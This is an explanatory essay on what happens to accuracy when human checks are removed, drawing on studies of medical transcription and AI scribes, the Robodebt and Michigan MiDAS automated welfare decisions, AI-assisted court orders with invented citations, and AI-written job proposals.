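Their success also depended on the kind of note and the kind of error. They removed 59% of the remaining errors from office notes, but only 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from operation reports. They removed 19 of the 31 nonsensical substitutions, but only 41 of the 174 deletions. Deletions are harder to notice than nonsense because a sentence with a missing word may still read well. One doctor prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor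 the doctor put it back.

The doctors sometimes missed even errors that transcriptionists had marked for them. When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that some doctors hardly review their notes before signing.

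The counts probably understate the transcriptionists' errors slightly. The students used the transcriptionist's version as a reference while preparing the standard, so they may have copied some of its mistakes. The people counting errors also missed some. Two of them independently checked 33 of the texts and found 329 errors between them, but only 171 of these were on both lists. If they missed errors independently, Pólya's formula gives an estimate of at most about 36 more that both missed.

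The study also provides little evidence about transcriptionists as implicit checks. It judged transcripts against what the doctor said, even if the doctor misspoke, so a transcriptionist who noticed "left knee" in a note about the right knee and asked about it would get no credit.

### If the doctor had worked alone

If the hospitals had sent the software's text straight to the doctors, and the doctors had removed 29% of its errors, the same share as they removed from the transcriptionists' versions, about 5,800 errors would have remained. That is 5.3 errors per 100 words, almost 18 times as many as in the actual signed notes. (Using the table's rounded rates, 0.4 and 0.3, gives a reduction of a quarter, which would leave about 5.6.) By the same method, clinically significant errors would have risen from 21 to about 240, more than one per note on average.

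The true figure is unknown but would probably be lower. The doctors in the study saw only the errors that transcriptionists had missed, which were presumably the hardest to spot, so they would probably have caught a larger share of the software's raw errors. Adjusting for the different mix of error types barely changes the estimate, to 5.4, but within each type the raw errors were probably easier to spot too.

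The doctors' attention would also have changed. The software's text averaged 38 errors per note, so it was clearly unfinished. But correcting that many errors takes time, and Zhou and colleagues note that doctors are already under pressure to spend less time on documentation. If doctors had caught errors at the same rate as in office notes, 3.1 errors per 100 words would have remained, and at their rate for discharge summaries, 6.2 would have remained.

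Without the transcriptionists, the doctors could hardly have produced signed notes as accurate as the real ones. They would have had to remove 96% of the software's errors themselves, a slightly larger share than the transcriptionists removed.

A 2011 study of breast imaging reports by Basma and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues cite, compares the two arrangements more directly. It found major errors in 23% of the reports made with speech recognition and in 4% of those that a typist had transcribed from dictation. The software has improved since then. In *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the final report on the project's grant, Zhou says that doctors at both health systems now mainly dictate straight into the patient's record and correct the text themselves.

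### Drafts written from a conversation

Many doctors no longer dictate. An *AI scribe* records the consultation, and a language model turns the conversation into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. The model selects what goes in the note, so it can leave out something important or add something nobody said.

AI scribes still mishear words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a clinic that works in Dutch, describes one draft that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, and another that turned the blood pressure drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor is unlikely to sign either. The clinic also once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's draft, because the patient had talked about their cancer treatment. That error is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary medical advice.

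*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, most of which used actors as patients or were written for the purpose. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each error that seemed important, and a third decided when they disagreed. At least one error survived this process in 31% of the notes. Some notes described physical examinations in consultations held by telephone. One note halved the dose of a painkiller. Another listed an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

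The scribes had no access to patients' records, which in a real clinic might supply names and dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 25%.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model more lenient instructions for confirming errors, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error. Two clinicians who reviewed samples agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, but they also considered all 13 of the rejected ones genuine, so 31% is probably too low by their standard. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe company's comparison, which found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes.

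Doctors using an AI scribe in practice have reported problems about as often. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis assessed 356 drafts of notes on their own patients in 2024. They had concerns about 32% of the drafts, and reported omissions in 18% and inventions in 11.5%. They found an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3% of the drafts. If those drafts were typical of the 7,545 that the scribe produced during the two-month pilot, about 400 contained such an error. The true number could be higher, because doctors would not have reported errors they overlooked.

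### How many of the scribe's errors doctors catch

None of these figures gives the number of errors in the notes doctors sign. Fox and colleagues say that their study doesn't measure what a signing clinician catches, and Taylor and colleagues assessed only the drafts.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest in design to Zhou's. At a hospital in Seoul, six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. The AI model worked from written records, not a conversation. Three other doctors, who didn't know which notes were which, rated the notes written without AI, the AI drafts and the edited drafts on a five-point scale.

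The unedited AI drafts scored highest for correctness, at 4.45 points, followed by the edited drafts at 4.38 and the doctors' own notes at 4.20. Editing seems to have made the drafts slightly less correct, although the raters may have come to recognise the AI drafts, since each came up six times, once for every doctor who edited it. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness, where the edited ones did better.

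Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for specific errors. They found one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single error, and the doctors had written up the same case themselves shortly before.

Six drafts left something out. Of the 36 notes that doctors had written themselves on those cases, 21 left out the same thing. Song and colleagues infer that the missing details were not very important. The overlap could also mean that doctors and the model tend to overlook the same things, in which case a doctor's review would protect poorly against the model's omissions.

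Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty replies, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Doctors may miss errors in AI scribes' notes at a different rate, because consultation notes are longer than these replies and the doctors in the test had not met the patients.

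### Why counting edits is not enough

Software can easily record how much a doctor changes a draft, but this doesn't reliably show how carefully the doctor checked it. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the drafts unchanged. The averages for individual doctors ranged from 2% to 69%. An unedited draft may have been accurate, or the doctor may not have read it.

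Many edits concern medical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medications, while only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. The study included only notes that doctors had edited, so these figures don't measure how often doctors edit notes.

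In Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians at the same institution explained why they edited the drafts. Some had corrected drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, or that stated a possible diagnosis as definite. Clinicians also edited notes to satisfy insurers, protect themselves from lawsuits or shorten the text, and a count of edits doesn't separate these changes from corrections of errors.

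Some edits add facts that were missing from the AI scribe's input. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 notes from an AI scribe made by Abridge, the company where several of them worked. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. The doctor may have seen a new test result, for example, or spoken to a colleague. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted 2,274. Some additions may have restored details the scribe left out, and others may have recorded things that nobody had said aloud.

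A recording was enough to check dictation for errors, but a recording of the consultation is not enough to check a signed note, because the doctor may add correct information from other sources. To repeat Zhou's count with AI scribes, researchers would have to keep the recording, the draft and the signed note, and find out what the doctor knew from those other sources. Otherwise they would count correct additions as inventions.

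The additions also show what a hospital would lose if it put the scribe's draft straight into the record. A doctor who writes or edits a note brings in knowledge from outside the conversation, and may realise while doing so that a test result contradicts what the patient said. Doctors who only approve drafts may do this less well if they fall out of practice.

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration compared human notes with unedited AI drafts. UW Medicine reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who had written which. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that the largest difference was for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the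 AI drafts 20.3. In Song's study the AI drafts did better than the doctors' notes, but the doctors spent little more than a minute on each note, and the model had written records to work from. The results evidently depend on how much time the person has and what material the model receives.

### What copy editors and fact-checkers do

A newspaper or magazine article also passes through several hands, but no recording settles whether everything in it is true. An article might say, "The bridge, which opened in 1932, carries 40,000 cars a day, according to its chief engineer, Maria Lopez." A fact-checker would separately confirm the year, the traffic figure, the spelling of the name, the job title and whether Lopez said this, perhaps by looking up the bridge's records and telephoning Lopez.

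A copy editor reads the same sentence mainly for grammar, spelling, style and consistency, and might notice that a later paragraph contradicts it by calling the bridge 50 years old. Finding such contradictions is part of the copy editor's job, so this is an explicit check, like the fact-checker's.

Newspaper copy editors have traditionally also written headlines and shortened stories to fit the page. Both tasks can expose errors. An editor who wants to write "Bridge traffic doubles" has to look for the earlier traffic figure, and may discover that the story doesn't give one. An editor who cuts a paragraph has to check that nothing later depends on it. If software writes the headline and a web page has room for any length of story, nobody needs to read the article for either purpose.

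Counting a copy editor's changes would be as misleading as counting a doctor's edits to a transcript, because most of the copy editor's changes may concern commas, while a single question about a name could keep the newspaper from accusing the wrong person of a crime.

### Comparing manuscripts with published articles

Versions are easier to compare at academic journals because journals receive a complete manuscript and later publish the finished article. The programme of the *Fifth International Congress on Peer Review and Biomedical Publication* (Chicago, 2005) lists two studies of this kind. Lee, Boyd and Bero examined editorial changes to manuscripts in major medical journals, and Altman and colleagues compared the submitted and published reports of randomised trials.

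Such comparisons measure the combined work of everyone involved. Between submission and publication, the referees ask for changes, the editor decides which are necessary, the authors rewrite the paper and a copy editor corrects it. In Cobo's trial at *Medicina Clínica*, the gain from the usual review cannot be attributed to the referees or the editors alone. The scores also reflected how well a paper reported its research, not how many false statements it contained. To isolate the copy editor's contribution, researchers would have to start from the version the journal accepted after peer review.

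*Preprints*, the versions of papers that authors post online before a journal has reviewed them, are easier to obtain than submitted manuscripts. But an author may post a preprint after another journal's referees have criticised the paper. The preprint then contains fewer errors than the original manuscript, which makes peer review look less useful. The comparison also excludes papers that no journal accepts, because they have no published version. Peer review seems to work best at rejecting very bad papers, so leaving them out hides much of its effect.

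Random assignment avoids some of these problems. The congress programme also lists a trial by Fišter and colleagues that compared standard practice with two ways for editors to improve the accuracy of references: a brief reminder and an educational intervention. Because manuscripts are assigned to treatments by chance, differences between authors are unlikely to explain a difference in the results.

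### When newspapers cut their copy desks

There is much less evidence about copy editors and fact-checkers than about transcriptionists. No study like Zhou's seems to have counted how many factual errors reach a newspaper's copy editors and how many get past them. It is therefore hard to say what happens to accuracy when a newspaper dismisses copy editors, as when *The New York Times* abolished its separate copy desk in 2017.

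Published corrections are an unreliable measure of errors because they can fall while errors increase. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 errors a year and corrects 5% of them, or 50. After cutting its copy desk, it prints 1,500 errors a year but corrects only 3% because it has fewer people to handle complaints. The number of corrections falls to 45.

A before-and-after comparison may also reflect changes other than the loss of copy editors. A newspaper that cuts its copy desk to save money may also dismiss reporters, and the rest may have to write more stories in less time. Errors could then increase even if the copy editors had caught very few. If reporters also begin drafting with AI, the remaining editors face fabrications, which used to be rare. Newspapers have already printed some that AI produced.

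A newspaper could measure the effect of cutting its copy editors by saving each story as the reporter filed it. Fact-checkers would check the filed and printed versions of a random sample against documents and with the people quoted. If they did this for several months before and after the cut, the printed versions would show whether readers were getting more errors. The filed versions would show whether reporters had become more careful once they knew that nobody would read their work after them.

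## Inquiries and case reports where a check was removed or skipped

When a government takes people out of a process and enough goes wrong, an inquiry may later establish what those people used to do. The fullest such account concerns Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015 and demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits. Many of them owed less than the government claimed, or nothing.

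### From a discrepancy to a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services assessed benefits by the fortnight, so someone who earned nothing in a given fortnight could receive the full payment for it, whatever they had earned earlier in the year. But employers reported earnings to the tax office by the year. The department compared these annual figures with what recipients had declared and investigated the differences.

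*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how this worked before and after automation. Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. The comparison identified roughly 300,000 likely overpayments a year, but the department's compliance officers had time to investigate only about 20,000, which they chose by risk. In July 2016 the department began moving this work to an online system, which it expected to handle 783,000 cases in its first year.

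| Task | Compliance officers before July 2015 | Online system from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting the recipient | An officer asked for payslips, using a legal notice if necessary | The system sent a letter and a reminder, at first without the compliance team's telephone number |
| Obtaining missing pay records | The officer required the employer to supply them | The recipient had to find them |
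| Entering each fortnight's earnings | The officer did this | The recipient did this |
| Calculating a debt without fortnightly figures | The officer could average the annual figure after trying "every possible means" of getting the real ones | The system averaged the annual figure automatically |
| Adding a 10% penalty | The officer first considered whether the recipient had a reasonable excuse | The system added it unless the recipient reported personal factors that had affected their declarations |

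Officers still looked at some cases, such as those in which the system rejected a recipient's evidence. But if a recipient didn't reply, the system could calculate a debt and send the bill without anyone looking at the case.

The old procedure caught errors in the tax data. If a recipient had declared wages from McDonald's under the nickname "Maccas", the online system could treat the two names as different employers and count the wages twice. An officer could resolve this by searching the business register or asking the recipient. Officers also found that employers had given the tax office the wrong dates of employment. Between 2007 and 2010, the department dropped between 17% and 25.5% of discrepancies each year after contacting the recipient.

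This work was partly an explicit check, since officers had to establish whether a debt existed. But an officer's immediate purpose in writing to an employer was to get the numbers the debt calculator needed, and doing so also exposed any mistakes in the dates. When the department planned the online system, it treated these requests mainly as an expense, and ending them was one of its main expected savings.

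Ombudsman staff later described the change in similar terms. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues write that the method of calculating a debt had stayed the same, but the information used was "qualitatively different". The system could calculate an accurate debt if the recipient was willing and able to supply accurate records. Some of those records were up to six years old, and nobody had warned recipients to keep them.

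### What averaging did to irregular earnings

Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, a total of $26,000 over 13 fortnights, and then loses the job. During the second half, the worker claims benefits and truthfully reports no income.

If the system spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, it shows earnings of $1,000 in each. The worker then appears to have earned a wage while on benefits for 13 fortnights. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. An income of $1,000 would reduce the benefit by $450, so the system would calculate an overpayment of 13 × $450, or $5,850. A 10% penalty would bring the bill to $6,435. The worker owes nothing, and a single payslip from the end of the job might be enough to show it.

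The error depends on the job dates the employer gave the tax office. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only half the year, the system would have averaged the wages over those 13 fortnights and found no overlap. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. A student who worked for two weeks in each holiday could also appear to have had one continuous job. People with steady wages all year were much less likely to be affected, and averaging sometimes worked in a recipient's favour.

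The department's own guidelines, which Glenn quotes, warned that averaging could give an incorrect result if income varied greatly or a job lasted only part of the year. When Glenn's office asked how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department replied that it had done no modelling.

Glenn investigated a complaint from a woman he calls Ms C, who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. She went through the online system and received a bill for $4,386.09. One employer had closed, and another had archived its records. After she supplied payslips and other evidence, the department reassessed the debt manually and reduced it to $507.55. By then a debt collection agency had demanded immediate payment, and she told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress.

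Many recipients never supplied any evidence. In pilot tests in 2015, only about 40% contacted the department after its first letter. Some of the people it wrote to had stopped claiming benefits years before and had since moved. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, according to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. The commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), adds that some of these people had confirmed their annual earnings online without being warned that the system would then average them.

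### Warnings that changed nothing

The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion of debts.

Many people had recognised the problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal sent to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. Members of an appeals tribunal later set aside debts because an average did not prove what a person had actually earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging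 was not permissible, but the Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised. In November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had given similar advice, the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that an assistant director in the compliance branch expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. Other employees told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

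Several checks detected the errors in this case, but the errors still got through. Calculations based on detection rates assume that someone corrects each error a checker finds. A tribunal member who correctly rejects one averaged debt does not help the next recipient if the department keeps using averages. Tribunal decisions at this level were not published, which made them easier to ignore. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends publishing such decisions when they raise significant points of law, and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems to managers.

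The Ombudsman's investigation made matters worse in one respect, because ministers and officials cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Glenn had criticised the letters, the website and the planning, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available". Officials had misled his office while he was preparing the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

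Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of the online cases ended without a debt after contact with the recipient, similar to the share under the manual process. But the department had previously investigated the most suspicious discrepancies, and the online system dealt with the rest. Glenn notes in his report that a larger share of these might not have been real debts. If so, more than 20% should have ended without a debt, and the unchanged figure may mean that the new process was missing errors that officers would have caught.

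### How much of this was automation

Most of the scheme's legal defects did not depend on automation. From July 2015 the department ran an interim version in which officers handled about 100,000 cases by hand. The department had changed the officers' role, so they no longer requested pay records from employers, and if a recipient did not respond, they averaged the annual figure themselves.

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summarises the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The interim version suggests that having a human is not enough, because an officer who applies the same average to the same tax data will produce the same false debt. Officers had previously protected recipients because they had to obtain fortnightly records, and had the legal power to demand them and enough time for each case.

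Still, as in the old process, every recipient who responded under the interim version spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the figures correctly. Glenn's report criticises the department's project managers for overlooking this difference when they moved to the online system.

Automation also greatly increased the number of people affected. From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers used to investigate in a year. If officers had applied the bad rule slowly, it might have produced complaints and tribunal decisions before it reached so many people. But for almost three years after the public outcry began, officials ignored the warnings they did receive, so a slower scheme might have lasted longer.

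A lawful automated version of the scheme seems possible. The system could have requested payroll records from employers and passed a case to an officer whenever the records were missing. This would have cost more and recovered less, and the government had approved the scheme for its savings. Nobody has estimated how many of the false debts came from removing the officers and how many from accepting averages as proof. The two causes are hard to separate because the department could remove the officers only by accepting averages.

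### Michigan's fraud decisions with and without staff

Michigan had made a similar mistake a few years earlier, and its reviews allow a rough comparison between decisions made by a computer alone and decisions that involved staff. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Until August 2015, the system could decide on its own that a claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty.

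The state reviewed these decisions in stages. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% after a review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for cases in which staff had some involvement. The completed review reversed about 44,000 decisions in total, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Michigan Public (2017) gives the number of cases of each kind in that review and the reversal rate for the computer's decisions.

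| Review | Who made the original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim results, May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Completed review, August 2017 | All other cases | 22,589 | about 44% |

The last percentage is calculated from rounded published figures, so the true percentage could be anywhere from about 40% to 47%. If the agency reversed 85% of the computer's 40,195 decisions, about 34,200 reversals came from those, and the remaining 9,800 or so must have come from the other 22,589 cases.

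Later accounts, such as one from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), still give the error rate as 93%, but the completed review supports a rate of 85% for the computer's decisions.

Staff involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases staff saw, because the agency did not choose those cases at random. For example, the computer may have decided alone when the claimant had not replied, and the evidence in those cases may have been weaker. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed many findings because employers did not supply the weekly wage records needed to support them.

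In 72% of the interim reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which made the person appear to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This is the Robodebt error over a shorter period, and the staff had let it through. Without those cases, reviewers would have reversed 1,924 of the remaining 9,506 findings, or about 20% instead of 47.5%. More than half of the staff-assisted failures therefore seem to have come from one rule that both the computer and the employees used.

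In another 15% of the interim reversals, or about 1,000 cases, reviewers reached the claimant and obtained information that the agency had not had. The Australian compliance officers had also learned facts missing from the file by contacting the person concerned.

Michigan stopped letting its MiDAS computer system make fraud decisions alone in August 2015, and later refunded about $20.8 million. It has since begun using AI to process applications for food aid. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes an expert who says people should review the results, and should know the system's limits so that they don't defer to it too readily. The MiDAS figures suggest that reviewers also need evidence that hasn't already been averaged or summarised by the system.

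### Two court orders that skipped review

Courts have had smaller failures in which a document skipped an explicit check. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued orders containing errors that came from AI-assisted drafts. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges what had happened, and they replied by letter in October.

In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. Wingate (2025) writes that drafts normally went through several levels of review, including a citation check, but that this one went onto the court's public record on 20 July before any of this review. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research in a case about a company's shares, against Judge Julien Neals's policy. Neals (2025) writes that the court issued an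 early draft on 30 June that also had not been through the usual review.

Between them, the two orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Defence lawyers noticed the errors in both cases. In Mississippi, they asked the court to clarify or correct the order, and the court replaced it three days after issuing it. In New Jersey, they wrote to the court on 22 July, about three weeks after the decision.

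The defendants' lawyers were well placed to catch these mistakes because they knew the case and what their clients had said, and they had to read the orders closely to find out what the court had decided. Their reading was an implicit check on the judge, and it worked when the explicit check had not taken place. It may work less well when a party has no lawyer, or when a mistake is hard to recognise from knowledge of the case.

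Both judges attribute the failure to people rather than AI and imply that the normal review would have stopped it. Their claim is plausible, especially for invented quotations, but the letters are the judges' own explanations and nobody tested it. A researcher could have mixed the withdrawn drafts with sound drafts and given them to clerks in other courts to see how many errors they found.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review process. Both courts already used citation-checking software with built-in AI and expected clerks to verify its results.

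The printing rule is the more interesting remedy because it produces evidence that the check took place. A clerk can tick a box without looking anything up, but can't print a case that isn't in the database. The rule does less to catch the other errors in these orders, such as words a defendant never said or named people who have no connection with the lawsuit. To find those, the second clerk has to check the order against the parties' filings.

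### Finding a case as proof that it exists

Wingate's rule deliberately restores a protection that legal research used to provide as a side effect. Lawyers found and read earlier decisions to build an argument, which also confirmed that the cases were real.

This protection was limited, because a lawyer could copy a reference, mistakes included, from a textbook or an old brief without opening the case. A lawyer who did read the case could still misunderstand it. But an entirely invented decision was very unlikely to enter a brief by accident, because somebody earlier in the chain had normally seen the actual decision. Now that a language model can write the citation, later readers can no longer assume that anyone has.

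Some courts now explicitly require a check that used to happen as a side effect of other work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites research by Magesh and colleagues, who found that AI research tools connected to legal databases still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Asking such a tool whether a case exists is therefore no substitute for opening the case. The library also discusses how legal databases represent invented authorities, which they now have to do because real court documents mention them. Finding a case's name in a database may thus be weaker proof that the case exists than it used to be, so a careful lawyer has to open the decision itself.

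In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers removed invented cases from a document but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court found that this did not correct the document, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A lawyer who had started by reading cases would have had a source for each statement before writing it.

Book recommendations used to have a similar safeguard, since a person who recommends a book has usually read it or at least seen a copy. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented titles to real, well-known novelists. The list's writer had used AI without checking the results, and it appeared in a supplement that an outside company supplied to newspapers. The newspaper said that its newsroom had neither produced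 nor approved the supplement, so its usual copy editing had not applied.

Readers soon discovered the problem when the list circulated online. Anyone who tried to buy or borrow one of the ten nonexistent books would also have discovered it, just as a lawyer who tries to print a fictitious case finds that there is nothing to print. But the newspaper had already distributed the list by then, so the step of retrieving the books had passed from the writer to the readers.

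Invented cases shift work onto other people in the same way. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that they waste the time and money of both the opposing party and the court. A lawyer who skips the search saves perhaps an hour, but several other people then have to search for a case that isn't there. Becoming confident that a case doesn't exist takes longer than opening one that does, because a failed search may only mean a wrong page number or an incomplete database.

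### Counting the failures that somebody caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated fabrications in legal documents. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 2025, when the database was new.

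Most of the American cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 885 of these entries and 587 that involved lawyers. People without lawyers have no paralegal or senior colleague to check their filings, and may not have access to a good legal database, so they have fewer chances to discover that a case is invented. But the numbers don't show that they are more likely than lawyers to cite one, because Vaquill's count doesn't include the people in either group who used AI and filed accurate documents.

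The American entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Some of this increase probably reflects wider use of AI, and some may come from opponents and judges who now look for fabrications. The count depends on how many errors people catch as well as on how many there are.

Charlotin limits the database *AI Hallucination Cases* to cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not cover all fake citations in court filings. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, also stresses that these are cases in which somebody was caught. An invented case that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up would not appear in the database, and might have influenced the result.

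To calculate a rate, researchers would need the number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody records, and the number containing fabrications, including those that courts missed. A court could estimate the second number by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. If it did the same with filings from before 2022, it would also learn how often lawyers used to cite cases that could not be found, which researchers need to know to judge how well the old research process worked.

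Official inquiries are selective in a different way, because governments set them up after serious failures and investigators then search the records for warnings. The Australian government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, and it would have been surprising if none of them had contained an objection. Nobody searches the files of automated systems that worked well to see whether officials objected to those too. The Robodebt records show that officials ignored warnings that proved correct, but they can't show how often such warnings turn out to be wrong, or how many agencies have removed a similar group of officers and lost very little.

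## Submission records and the effort of writing as a filter

Until recently a research paper took weeks to write, and many people probably decided that a weak result wasn't worth writing up, so editors and referees never saw it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes something similar at arXiv, the largest preprint server. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, so arXiv's volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few submitters who went far beyond it. The limit came from the time that writing took, though nobody had set it as a check on quality, and language models have removed much of it.

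### How a cost can act as a check

Suppose publication is worth 20 weeks of work to an author, and referees accept 40% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones. Submitting a strong paper is then worth eight weeks on average, and submitting a weak one is worth two. If a paper takes four weeks to write, only authors with strong results will write one. Out of 100 possible strong papers and 300 possible weak ones, the journal receives only the 100 strong ones and accepts 40. If writing takes a day, the journal receives all 400 and accepts 40 strong papers and 30 weak ones. The referees are as accurate as before, but they have four times as many papers to review, and 43% of the accepted papers are weak.

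Effort can also be evidence about the author. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies an argument that the economist Michael Spence made in 1973. It assumes that readers can't observe ability directly and that able people can produce good writing with less effort than others, so readers treat good writing as a sign of ability. Suppose a well-tailored job application takes an able programmer one hour and a weak one three, and either would spend up to two hours for the better chance of getting the job. Only the able programmer will write it. If a tool can write it for either of them in a minute, both will send one, and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

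Writing may also expose an author's own mistakes. For example, someone describing a method in detail may realise that a step is missing. Of these effects, this one is most like a typist's query about a damages figure, and it leaves as little record.

### Cover letters before and after a writing tool

The best evidence on whether readers have lost a useful signal comes from Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs by sending a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that writes the proposal from the job description.

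Galdin and Silbert measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job descriptions. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because workers had spent more time on better-tailored proposals, and workers who spent more time were more likely to complete the job. After the models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI writing tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less time.

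Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on the same site for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a web programming language. After the tool appeared, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which those were. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%.

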